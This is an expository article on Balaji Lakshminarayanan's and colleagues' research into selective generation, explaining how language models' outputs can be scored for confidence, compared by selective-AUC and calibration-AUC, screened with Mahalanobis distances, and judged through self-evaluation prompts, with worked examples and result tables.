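# Balaji Lakshminarayanan's work on selective generation: when a language model should withhold its answer

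## What selective generation is and how it is measured

Selective generation is the practice of showing a language model's output only when a score predicts that the output is good, and withholding it otherwise. By default, models that write summaries, translations or replies to questions always produce something, even when a question is beyond their knowledge or an article is unlike any in their training data. The output is still fluent in these cases, so fluency does little to help readers tell a bad output from a good one. Withholding an output, or abstention, can mean hiding a summary, switching off a translation feature or replying "I don't know".

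Better models have not removed the need for selective generation. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that the best model it had tested on FACTS, its suite of factuality tests, was its own Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 68.8%. Answers at that level of accuracy are hard to use unless the reader has some idea which three in ten to distrust. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose, before answering, between solving a query and handing it to a stronger system. Prompting alone did not produce reliable choices, and the models tended to attempt queries they could not solve. These were open models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not fully apply to the largest systems.

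Balaji Lakshminarayanan studied uncertainty in neural networks before he worked on selective generation. He did his PhD with the statistician Yee Whye Teh at University College London's Gatsby Unit. The alumni list on the *People* page of Teh's group at the University of Oxford lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His Google Research profile, *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*, still lists him at Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. In 2017, he introduced deep ensembles with Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell. This method trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and averages their predictions. When the copies disagree, the average spreads over several labels, which is a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

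Lakshminarayanan named a May 2022 talk after the wider aim, *Building neural networks that know what they don't know*. He wrote in the abstract that deep networks can make overconfident errors and assign high confidence to inputs far from the training data. As remedies, he presented better ensembles and a way to make a single network sensitive to the distance between an input and its training data. An ensemble of N networks takes N times the computation of a single network for each prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), which Lakshminarayanan wrote with Ren, Luo and others, describes that as infeasible in practice for models that write text. They looked for scores they could get from the model itself with almost no extra computation.

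### From classifiers to text

Selective generation builds on an older idea, selective prediction, in which a classifier (a model that picks one label from a fixed list) may decline to pick. Ren and colleagues trace it to a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. K. Chow, who let the machine reject a doubtful character. Suppose that an error carries a penalty of 1, a rejection a penalty of *d* and a correct label no penalty. If the best label has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the machine should answer whenever *p* is at least 1 − *d*. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of that for an error, the machine should answer when the best label is at least 80% likely to be right.

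A neural classifier produces a candidate for *p* without extra computation. Its last layer gives each label a probability, these add up to 1, and the largest (the maximum softmax probability) is the usual confidence score. This score is often too high on unfamiliar inputs, a problem that deep ensembles were designed to correct.

*PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), with Lakshminarayanan as last author, included selective prediction in a broader test of large models. It defined a reliable model as one that predicts well and performs consistently across tasks involving uncertainty, unfamiliar data and adaptation to new data. The test covered ten types of task, including selective prediction, over 40 datasets. The researchers found no standard measure for selective prediction, so they used two. The first is accuracy on the remaining examples as the model rejects more of them. The second,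 oracle collaborative accuracy, is the combined accuracy of the model and an expert who handles the rejected examples and is always right. This is closer to how a moderation team might work with a classifier. The language tasks included detecting toxic comments and judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the model was still choosing among labels.

Free text has no fixed list of possible answers. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each step is a classification over the entire vocabulary. The input at each step includes the text so far, so a bad token can affect the ones after it. Even if every token independently had a 99% chance of being acceptable, a hundred-token summary would contain no bad tokens only about 37% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, and Ren and colleagues argue that errors grow as the model continues from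 its own mistakes.

The number of possible bad outputs is also enormous. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them worthless, though some of the worthless ones read well. Ren and colleagues found that a summarisation model trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted", which is grammatical and probably true but doesn't summarise the article.

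A third difficulty is that many answers can be right. "Shakespeare", "William Shakespeare" and "It was Shakespeare" are all correct answers to the question of who wrote *Hamlet*. A model that puts 90% of its probability on the correct author may split it over dozens of wordings, so that each has a low probability. A low top probability usually signals doubt about the answer in a classifier, but in a text model it can equally reflect the many ways to word the same answer.

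### What a model's own probabilities measure

The obvious confidence score for a text is nonetheless the probability that the model gave it. Write *x* for the input and *y* for an output of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T. At step *t* the model assigns the token *y*_t a probability that depends on the input and on all earlier tokens. The product of these token probabilities is the sequence likelihood:

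$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

In practice people work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Every factor is at most 1, so each further token can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. Long outputs score badly because they are long. The standard repair is length normalisation, which divides the sum by the number of tokens:

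$$\log \bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Perplexity is the same quantity with the sign reversed and the logarithm undone:

$$\mathrm{perplexity}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Low perplexity means that the model gave the text's tokens high probability on average. Perplexity falls exactly when the normalised likelihood rises, so ranking outputs from lowest to highest perplexity gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest normalised likelihood.

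Normalising for length can change which answer scores higher. For example, if each token has probability 0.5 in a two-token answer and 0.8 in a ten-token answer, the short answer has a sequence likelihood of 0.25 and the long one about 0.11, so the raw score favours the short answer. The normalised score favours the long answer because its perplexity is lower, at 1.25 against 2.

Both versions measure how expected a wording is given the model's training text, not whether it is true, and a common misconception can be highly expected. Likelihood does correlate with quality, because training rewards a model for assigning high probability to reference texts written by people. But the correlation weakens when inputs move away from the training data, and on questions that invite false beliefs, likelihood can rank wrong answers above right ones. Testing either claim requires a way to grade a confidence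 score.

### Grading a score by its ranking

A confidence score has two uses. The first is to pick the best of several candidate answers to one question, and plain accuracy measures how well the score does this. The second is to decide, across questions, which of the chosen answers to show. This second use is selective generation proper, and it also requires scores to be comparable between questions, such as one about tax law and one about birds. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which Lakshminarayanan also co-authored, therefore reports accuracy together with two measures of ranking across questions.

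To see how the measures behave, suppose a model answers five questions, and its answers score 0.9 (right), 0.8 (right), 0.6 (wrong), 0.5 (right) and 0.2 (wrong). The operator withholds the lowest-scoring answers first.

| Abstention rate | Scores of the answers still shown | Right answers among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 20% | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
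| 40% | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 60% | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The selective generation curve plots the last column against the first. It starts at ordinary accuracy and should rise as the model abstains more often. Here it dips at 40% abstention because the model withholds the right answer with score 0.5 before the wrong answer with score 0.6. If the model referred questions to the expert from *PLEX* instead of abstaining, their combined accuracy would reach 80% after one referral and stay there after the second, because the model's answer to the second question was already right.

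Selective-AUC is the area under the curve. If each row of the table counts as a step one fifth wide, the area is about 0.80. A perfect ranking of the same five answers would give 0.87, and a random ranking would give 0.60 on average. Selective-AUC depends on the quality of the model as well as the quality of the score, so a model that is right 90% of the time would average 0.90 even with random scores.

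Calibration-AUC measures only how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs. If the right answer has the higher score in every pair except one, where it scores 0.5 and the wrong answer scores 0.6, the calibration-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1.0, whatever the model's accuracy. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

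The same method works with other scores and other measures of quality. In the 2022 paper, a high score marks a suspect output, so Ren and colleagues remove the highest-scoring outputs first. The vertical axis of their curve shows average quality instead of accuracy, because a summary is seldom simply right or wrong. They measured the quality of summaries mainly with human ratings from 1 to 5.

The name calibration-AUC is a little misleading, because calibration strictly means that a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. The common measure of this is expected calibration error. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are sorted into bins by stated confidence, with each bin's gap weighted by the number of answers in it. Five answers are too few for more than one bin. Their scores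 average 0.60 and their accuracy is 60%, so the error is zero.

Halving every score lowers the average to 0.30 and leaves accuracy at 60%, so the calibration error rises from zero to 0.30. But the order of the five answers stays the same, and so do the table's accuracy column and the calibration-AUC. Conversely, a score that assigned 0.6 to every answer would have a calibration error of zero, but an operator could not use it to decide which answers to withhold first.

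Ren and colleagues grade their scores by ranking mainly because abstaining at a chosen rate requires only that the outputs be put in order. A developer also cannot improve a ranking measure by rescaling the scores afterward, as one can with calibration error. They also note that expected calibration error applies only to probabilities, while several of their scores are not probabilities (one is a difference that can be negative), and that the ground truth needed for a calibration test is hard to obtain for whole passages of text. *PLEX*, an earlier paper on classifiers, reported both expected calibration error and calibration-AUC.

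Chow's rule compares the score with a fixed threshold of 1 − *d*, which makes sense only if the score is a calibrated probability. With a threshold of 0.8, an operator would show two of the five answers in the example. After the scores are halved, the operator would withhold all five at the same threshold, although the ranking is unchanged. If a score is known only to rank answers well, the operator has to set the threshold another way, for instance by fixing the share of outputs to withhold or by testing thresholds on examples with known answers.

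## Measuring distance from the training data

Likelihood is least reliable on inputs unlike the training data, so one remedy is to measure how far an input is from that data. Ren and colleagues did this with vectors that the model already computes as it reads an input and writes an output. They tested whether this distance can detect unfamiliar text and help decide which outputs to withhold.

### From a text to a distance

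Their models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Both represent each token as a long vector of numbers (512 of them in the translation model) and revise it layer by layer. Averaging the encoder's final-layer vectors *h* over the *L* input tokens gives one embedding for the input. Averaging the decoder's final-layer vectors *g* over the *T* output tokens gives one for the output:

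$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i \qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

The next step is to fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the embeddings of the training inputs. This takes only their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new embedding from the training data is then

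$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Strictly, this is the squared distance. The inverse covariance converts each deviation into units of the data's spread. A deviation of 3 adds 1 to the total in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but 36 in a direction where it is 0.5.

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to broad background data:

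$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}_{\mathrm{in}}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_{0}(z)$$

A positive value means the text is closer to the background than to the training data. For summarisation the background was C4, a large collection of English web pages, and for translation it was ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs from the web. The output score works the same way, except that Ren and colleagues fitted the in-domain Gaussian to reference outputs written by people and the background Gaussian to the model's own outputs on web text. They therefore needed no reference summaries for the web pages. The background also contained the kind of poor output the model produces on unfamiliar text, which increases its contrast with the reference outputs.

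Suppose embeddings had two dimensions, both covariances were the identity matrix, the in-domain mean was (0, 0) and the background mean was (4, 0). The points (0, 3) and (3, 0) would be equally far from the training data, with an MD of 9. But (3, 0) lies in the direction of ordinary web text, so its distance from the background is 1 and its RMD is 9 − 1 = 8, while (0, 3) has a distance of 25 from the background and an RMD of 9 − 25 = −16.

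The subtraction comes from an earlier paper on classifiers by Ren, Fort and colleagues, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), with Lakshminarayanan as last author. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and tested whether MD could pick out images from a similar set, CIFAR-10. The two sets differed clearly along the 120 directions in which the embeddings varied most. Along the remaining directions both sets had similar distances, but there were so many of these directions that their sum obscured this difference. Subtracting a background distance nearly cancelled that sum and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned large pretrained models on the task. One image model reached 0.944 with plain MD and 0.931 with RMD.

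RMD can score a point as familiar even when it is far from all the data. In the two-dimensional example with identity covariances, RMD simplifies to 8*x* − 16, where *x* is the first coordinate, so the distant point (0, 100) also scores −16. If the background had a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, as broader data might, the same point would score about 7,500. Estimating the two covariances separately, as Ren and colleagues do, is therefore important. When the covariances are equal, RMD reduces to a linear boundary like that of logistic regression. Ren and colleagues also tested a binary classifier of this kind, trained to separate in-domain embeddings from background ones.

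### Detecting unfamiliar text

For the summarisation experiments, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a pretrained summarisation model, on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with very short summaries. They fitted each Gaussian to 10,000 examples. The unfamiliar texts were news from CNN and the Daily Mail, news from 38 publishers in the Newsroom dataset, and informal texts such as Reddit stories and the SAMSum dialogues. The AUROC measures how well a score ranks unfamiliar texts above BBC ones.

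| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten samples | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.956 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Binary classifier on output embeddings | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Perplexity was slightly worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model's summaries of them had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. This may be partly because some of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries copy a sentence from the article almost word for word, and copied text is easy to predict. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network, generates several outputs and averages their perplexity. Even with ten samples, it did no better than chance on this dataset.

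The translation experiments used an English-French model and 100,000 sentence pairs for each Gaussian. No score could reliably distinguish a collection of legal texts from the training domain. RMD on the inputs had an AUROC of 0.389, and no score did much better than 0.5. But the model translated these texts better than any others in the test. They averaged 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure that runs roughly from 0 to 1, against 0.674 for held-out sentences from the training domain. The legal texts also shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than the held-out sentences did (48.8% of distinct words against 45.4%). Although they came from a different source, they still resembled the training data, and an operator would have been right to show the translations.

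A set of news sentences from 2014 is a clearer example of unfamiliar text that the model translated well. Input RMD distinguished these sentences from the training domain with an AUROC of 0.798, but their translations had an average quality score of 0.731, again higher than that of the held-out sentences. If the model had withheld its answer whenever the input looked unfamiliar, the user would have lost good translations.

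### Combining distance with perplexity

To test whether a score predicts quality, Ren and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If the score and the human ratings put two summaries in the same order, the pair is concordant, and if they disagree, it is discordant. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a reversed ranking. At a tau of 0.3, the score orders 65% of pairs correctly. Ties, which are common with ratings from 1 to 5, require a correction.

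Perplexity picks up ambiguity in the text, while distance picks up a lack of relevant training data, so each can miss problems the other detects. The simplest way to combine them is to add their percentile ranks. An output at the 90th percentile for perplexity and the 40th for RMD gets 130, so the operator withholds it before one at the 50th percentile for both, which gets 100. This method needs no graded examples. Ren and colleagues also trained a linear regression on a tenth of the data to predict ROUGE-1, the word overlap between a summary and its reference, but an operator facing new kinds of input may not have the references this requires.

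They collected ratings for 100 summaries from each of four datasets and took the median of three raters' scores for each summary. The entailment model in the table is a separate network that judges whether the article supports the summary. The last column gives the area under the selective generation curve. The other columns give tau, with the sign reversed where a high score indicates a suspect output.

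| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 | 0.458 |
| Entailment model | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 | 0.469 |
| Binary classifier (output) | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 | 0.441 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 | 0.474 |
| Perplexity and output RMD, summed ranks | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 | 0.478 |
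| Regression on perplexity and both RMDs | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 | 0.481 |

The binary classifier was the best detector, but it is the worst score for predicting summary quality. It gives CNN articles and Reddit stories similar values, whereas RMD places CNN articles between BBC articles and Reddit stories, which matches the quality of their summaries. The average rating was about 3.5 for summaries of BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit and 1.9 for SAMSum.

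Those averages also explain much of RMD's success. A score that only identified the dataset would rank the pooled summaries fairly well, and input RMD comes close to being such a score. Its tau lies between −0.033 and 0.133 within each of the four datasets but reaches 0.336 when they are pooled, higher than perplexity's 0.300. RMD is nearly useless to an operator who receives only BBC articles. Its tau with those articles is 0.053, well within the range that chance would produce in a sample of 100 (roughly −0.13 to 0.13), and adding it to perplexity brings no improvement.

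But dataset identity is only part of the explanation. Within SAMSum, output RMD has a tau of 0.314, while perplexity's is close to zero. On CNN and Daily Mail, the combined scores reach 0.350 and 0.402, although neither component exceeds 0.19 alone. Combining them seems most useful for inputs somewhat outside the training domain, but 100 ratings per dataset are weak evidence for such a specific claim.

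The gains in area are small. Random abstention would keep average quality at about 0.54 on the paper's scale, where 1 is the top rating. An area below 0.54 suggests that the calculation left out part of the abstention range, so the areas are useful only for comparing scores with one another. In translation, summing the ranks raised the pooled tau from 0.286 to 0.361 and the area from 0.627 to 0.647. COMET, a quality estimator trained on human judgements, had an area of 0.644 but needs a separate large network.

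The combined score works best on the summaries that say only "All images are copyrighted." Among the CNN and Daily Mail examples, two of the three summaries it ranked worst were this sentence. One was the summary of a story about a man who fled the police into a creek in his underwear, and the other of a story about a crisp shaped like a skull. Both got the lowest possible rating. The three summaries it ranked best were each rated 4 out of 5.

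Another approach is to improve the probabilities themselves. *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues, 2023) compared deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SNGP, a method that makes a network's last layer sensitive to distance from the training data. They fine-tuned and tested a T5 language model on each of three summarisation datasets. Ten-model ensembles with SNGP had the highest average ROUGE-1, at 36.9 compared with 36.1 for a single ordinary model, and generally had better abstention curves than plain ensembles. On Reddit stories, Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest sequence-level calibration error of any method, but its summaries were worse, with ROUGE-1 falling from 26.1 to 24.3.

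### Removing the unfamiliar part

If only part of an input is unfamiliar, withholding the whole summary is wasteful. In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, Krishna, Zhao, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2022) used RMD to clean the input instead. They inserted lines of code, emojis, web addresses or random sentences into articles and conversations, then computed an RMD for each sentence from Gaussians fitted to sentence embeddings. Before summarising, they deleted every sentence that scored above the 99th percentile of clean sentences, a threshold that can be set without examples of noise.

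The sentence score separated noise from clean text with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91, depending on the type of noise, compared with 0.55 to 0.81 for the likelihood that GPT-2, an older language model, gave to each sentence. When random sentences made up half of the input, the medium-sized model's combined ROUGE score on BBC articles fell from 35.2 to 26.3, and filtering raised it to 32.3. With code in CNN and Daily Mail articles, the same model's score fell from 33.1 to 26.3, and filtering lowered it further to 25.4. A looser threshold that removed more text often made summaries worse, since losing real content could lower their quality more than leaving some noise in. All the noise was artificial, so the results may not carry over fully to real web pages.

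Krishna and colleagues also found a likely source of the copyright sentence in the training set, where it was the reference summary for 39 articles. After they added code to the BBC validation articles, the model produced the sentence 62 times, up from 7. They suggest that when a model can't process its input properly, it can produce sentences that were frequent in training, as if it had no input.

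### Tests on later models

Most large language models are now decoder-only, meaning that one network both reads the prompt and writes the reply. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on these too. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with eleven datasets for summarisation and question answering. With one averaged embedding per text, both MD and RMD were usually no better than random rejection. They were useful only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and sequence likelihood still did better there. This fits the weak result within the BBC data, because each of these tests also used a single dataset, where telling sources apart could not help.

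The reference point is harder to define for a general-purpose model, trained on a vast and usually unpublished mixture of data, than for a summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore fitted the Gaussian to tokens from answers that had passed a correctness test. They computed a distance for each generated token at every layer, averaged over the tokens, and used a linear regression to combine the layers' distances with sequence likelihood. On Llama, this version had an average rank of 2.9 among 14 methods, against 7.8 for likelihood alone, and added less than 8% to the running time.

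The new score requires graded answers for training, preferably from the same kind of task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it achieved 35% of the possible improvement over random rejection after training on that dataset. This fell to 12% when the training examples came from other datasets, while likelihood achieved 28% with no training. A hybrid that combined the distance and likelihood scores in another way also achieved 28%.

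Averaging may be part of the problem in the original method too. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give a toy example in which familiar texts have tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar ones have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Their method instead learns which tokens to weight. They also reran the BBC test with PEGASUS. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, their AUROC for perplexity (0.417) was similar to Ren and colleagues' result, but output MD reached only 0.627, compared with the 0.944 Ren and colleagues had reported. They appear to have fitted the Gaussian to the model's own outputs rather than to reference summaries, which might account for some of the gap. The learned weighting reached 0.935 on outputs and 0.975 on inputs.

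Later results have been more favorable to the background subtraction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compared plain MD with RMD on openly available models that locate items on a computer screen. RMD had the higher AUROC for every combination of model and dataset, in one case 0.781 compared with 0.506.

How much embeddings help depends on what other information is available. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores, including Mahalanobis distances, on three older decoder-only models. High scores were often only weakly linked to unsupported answers, and the ranking of the scores varied considerably across tasks and models. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong error detector from output-side information alone. Adding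 the model's internal vectors raised the AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions and by only 0.004 on open-ended generation.

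## Asking the model to judge its own answers

In their December 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues decided against distance scores for large language models because the training data is too large to serve as a reference point and extracting embeddings from a finished system takes a lot of engineering. Fine-tuning on human ratings can make likelihood follow quality more closely, but the ratings are expensive. They looked for a score that needs only the model's output probabilities. After the model writes an answer, they prompt it again to judge that answer and reply with a single letter.

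A letter avoids two weaknesses of sequence likelihood. It is one token long, so its score needs no correction for length, and the model can't split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. There was also evidence that models handle lettered choices well. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the largest models were shown lettered options, the probabilities they gave to the letters roughly matched how often each option was right.

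Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True). The model writes an answer, a new prompt shows it the question with that answer, and P(True) is the probability it gives to the letter for "True" rather than the letter for "False". Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved its judgments further on short answers, but less on code and worked mathematics. Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied how calibration changes with model size, and they didn't compare P(True) with sequence likelihood. Ren and colleagues made that comparison and tested several scores of this kind for selective generation.

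### Choosing among several answers

The first method, Sample and Select, turns free text into a multiple-choice question. The model writes several answers, a prompt lists them as A, B, C and so on, and the method selects the answer whose letter the model rates most probable. This is a reasonable way to choose an answer, but that letter's probability is a poor measure of confidence across questions.

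Part of the problem is position bias, where the probabilities change when the same answers appear in a different order. Averaging over all orders removes the bias, but four answers require averaging over 24 orders. When Ren and colleagues tried this averaging on the misconception questions of TruthfulQA, the calibration-AUC fell from 53.2% to 52.1%, and they kept the default order.

Probability dispersion is more serious. Suppose a model is 95% sure that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, and its candidates include both "Shakespeare" and "It was Shakespeare". The two split the probability, so the letter labelling each might get about 0.48. If another question has only one right candidate, its letter might get 0.95, even though the model is equally sure of both facts. Ren and colleagues say their remedy uses an unnormalised score, but they write it as the logarithm of the letter's probability. A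 logarithm preserves order, so 0.48 would still rank below 0.95. They acknowledge that the score still depends on the other candidates.

The model also divides the probability among the letters when every candidate is wrong, so a wrong answer can get a high score just by being more plausible than the rest. Ren and colleagues therefore add "None of the above" to the list and use the probability of its letter, with the sign reversed, as the confidence score. The method still returns one of the sampled answers, never "None of the above". This score also avoids the dispersion problem. If three right answers have a combined probability of 0.95, "None of the above" gets 0.05 however the 0.95 is split among them.

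Kadavath and colleagues had less success with this option. When they replaced one of the choices in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, because even their largest model chose it too rarely. Ranking questions by this option's probability is less demanding, because the probability can be too low on every question and still be higher on those where all the candidates are wrong.

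These problems persist. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models, which return a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. Given five identical copies of a correct option, a model without position bias would assign 20% to each. The average gap between the copies' highest and lowest probabilities ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Two of the models, Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, picked the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. On lists with no correct option, Liquid d1 and the third model, Jev, always chose an option, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87.

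### Judging one answer at a time

Sample and Eval shows the model a single answer and asks whether it is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", with A for yes and B for no. Only the two letters count:

$$p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

If A has probability 0.6, B has 0.2 and other tokens share the remaining 0.2, the score is 0.75. The score is nearly the same as P(True), except that the prompt asks about more than truth. It doesn't depend on the other candidates, so it is easier to compare across questions. A variant lists the other candidates in the prompt, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

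The hybrid method uses the comparison to choose an answer and the separate judgement to score it. With "None of the above" included, it works as follows:

1. Take a question *x*, a model and three prompts: one for writing an answer, one for choosing among answers and one for judging a single answer.
2. Sample *n* answers independently.
3. Add "None of the above" to the list.
4. Put the question and the list into the choosing prompt, and read off the probability of each letter.
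5. Keep the sampled answer with the most probable letter, *ŷ*, ignoring "None of the above".
6. Record the probability of the letter for "None of the above".
7. Put the question and *ŷ* into the judging prompt, and read off p(Yes).
8. Subtract the probability from step 6 from p(Yes).
9. Return *ŷ* and the difference, which is its confidence score.

The final score is therefore

$$s = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, \hat{y}) - p(\text{None of the above} \mid x, \{y_1, \dots, y_n\})$$

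Suppose the model gives its chosen answer a p(Yes) of 0.85 and gives "None of the above" 0.10. The score, which can range from −1 to 1, is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so a system with a threshold of zero shows the answer. On another question, p(Yes) is 0.55 and "None of the above" gets 0.60. The score is then −0.05, so the system abstains even though p(Yes) is slightly above 0.5. The zero threshold is illustrative, since Ren and colleagues ranked answers and did not set a cutoff.

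*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 is asked which US state produces the most peaches. Three of the four sampled answers correctly named California, and one named Georgia. The model gave the California answers a p(Yes) of 0.98 or 0.99 and the Georgia answer 0.42. In the comparison, it gave about 0.90 to the first California answer, even though two others named the same state, and about 0.001 to "None of the above". The chosen answer's hybrid score is therefore about 0.99.

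### Results on two models and two tasks

Ren and colleagues mainly tested PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, and also ran some of the methods on GPT-3 (text-davinci-003). For each question they sampled four answers at temperature 1, drawing each token with the probability the model assigned it, and removed duplicates. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and 1,000 Reddit posts from TL;DR, a summarisation dataset.

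Automatic judges graded the outputs. The judge for TruthfulQA was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human judgements, which predicts people's verdicts on truthfulness with 90–95% accuracy. The judge for TL;DR was a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, and was only 71% accurate. Random grading errors pull calibration-AUC towards 50%, so TL;DR is the weaker test.

All values in the table are percentages. The first three columns of numbers are for PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA. "NOTA" stands for "None of the above", which was not available for GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens.

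| Score | Accuracy | Calibration-AUC | Selective-AUC | Calibration-AUC, GPT-3 on TruthfulQA | Calibration-AUC, PaLM-2 on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.2 | 39.8 | 33.6 | 40.5 | 49.8 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 52.8 | 50.1 | 42.2 | 42.1 | 53.2 |
| Sample and Select | 58.3 | 53.2 | 48.6 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Sample and Select with NOTA | 58.1 | 72.6 | 56.6 | – | 49.5 |
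| Sample and Eval | 59.1 | 73.8 | 58.2 | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| Sample and Eval with other candidates | 59.0 | 68.8 | 55.7 | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| Hybrid | 58.3 | 73.8 | 57.4 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Hybrid with NOTA | 58.1 | 75.3 | 58.1 | – | 52.1 |

On TruthfulQA, sequence likelihood was worse than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, with both models. With PaLM-2, Sample and Select chose better answers, but its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones across questions. Adding "None of the above" as an option raised the method's calibration-AUC by 19 points and left accuracy almost unchanged.

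The full hybrid had the highest calibration-AUC, but plain Sample and Eval was slightly better on accuracy and selective-AUC. With 817 questions, the standard error of a calibration-AUC is roughly two points, so the hybrid's 1.5-point lead is weak evidence that the extra steps help. Like the areas in the 2022 paper, selective-AUC is useful only for comparing scores within one set of results. Sample and Select's selective-AUC of 48.6% is far below its accuracy of 58.3%, and the paper doesn't state which abstention rates the area covers.

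The other two experiments give much less support to the claim in the paper's title that self-evaluation improves selective generation. With GPT-3, self-evaluation raised accuracy from 67.2% to 72.2%, but no score had a calibration-AUC above 51.7%. Self-evaluation therefore helped GPT-3 choose among four answers but not decide which of the chosen answers to withhold. The missing option can't fully explain this, because plain Sample and Eval doesn't use it and reached a calibration-AUC of 73.8% with PaLM-2. On TL;DR, the full hybrid scored 52.1%, below the 53.2% of length-normalised likelihood, which requires no extra computation. The difference is within the margin of error, as is most of the variation in that column.

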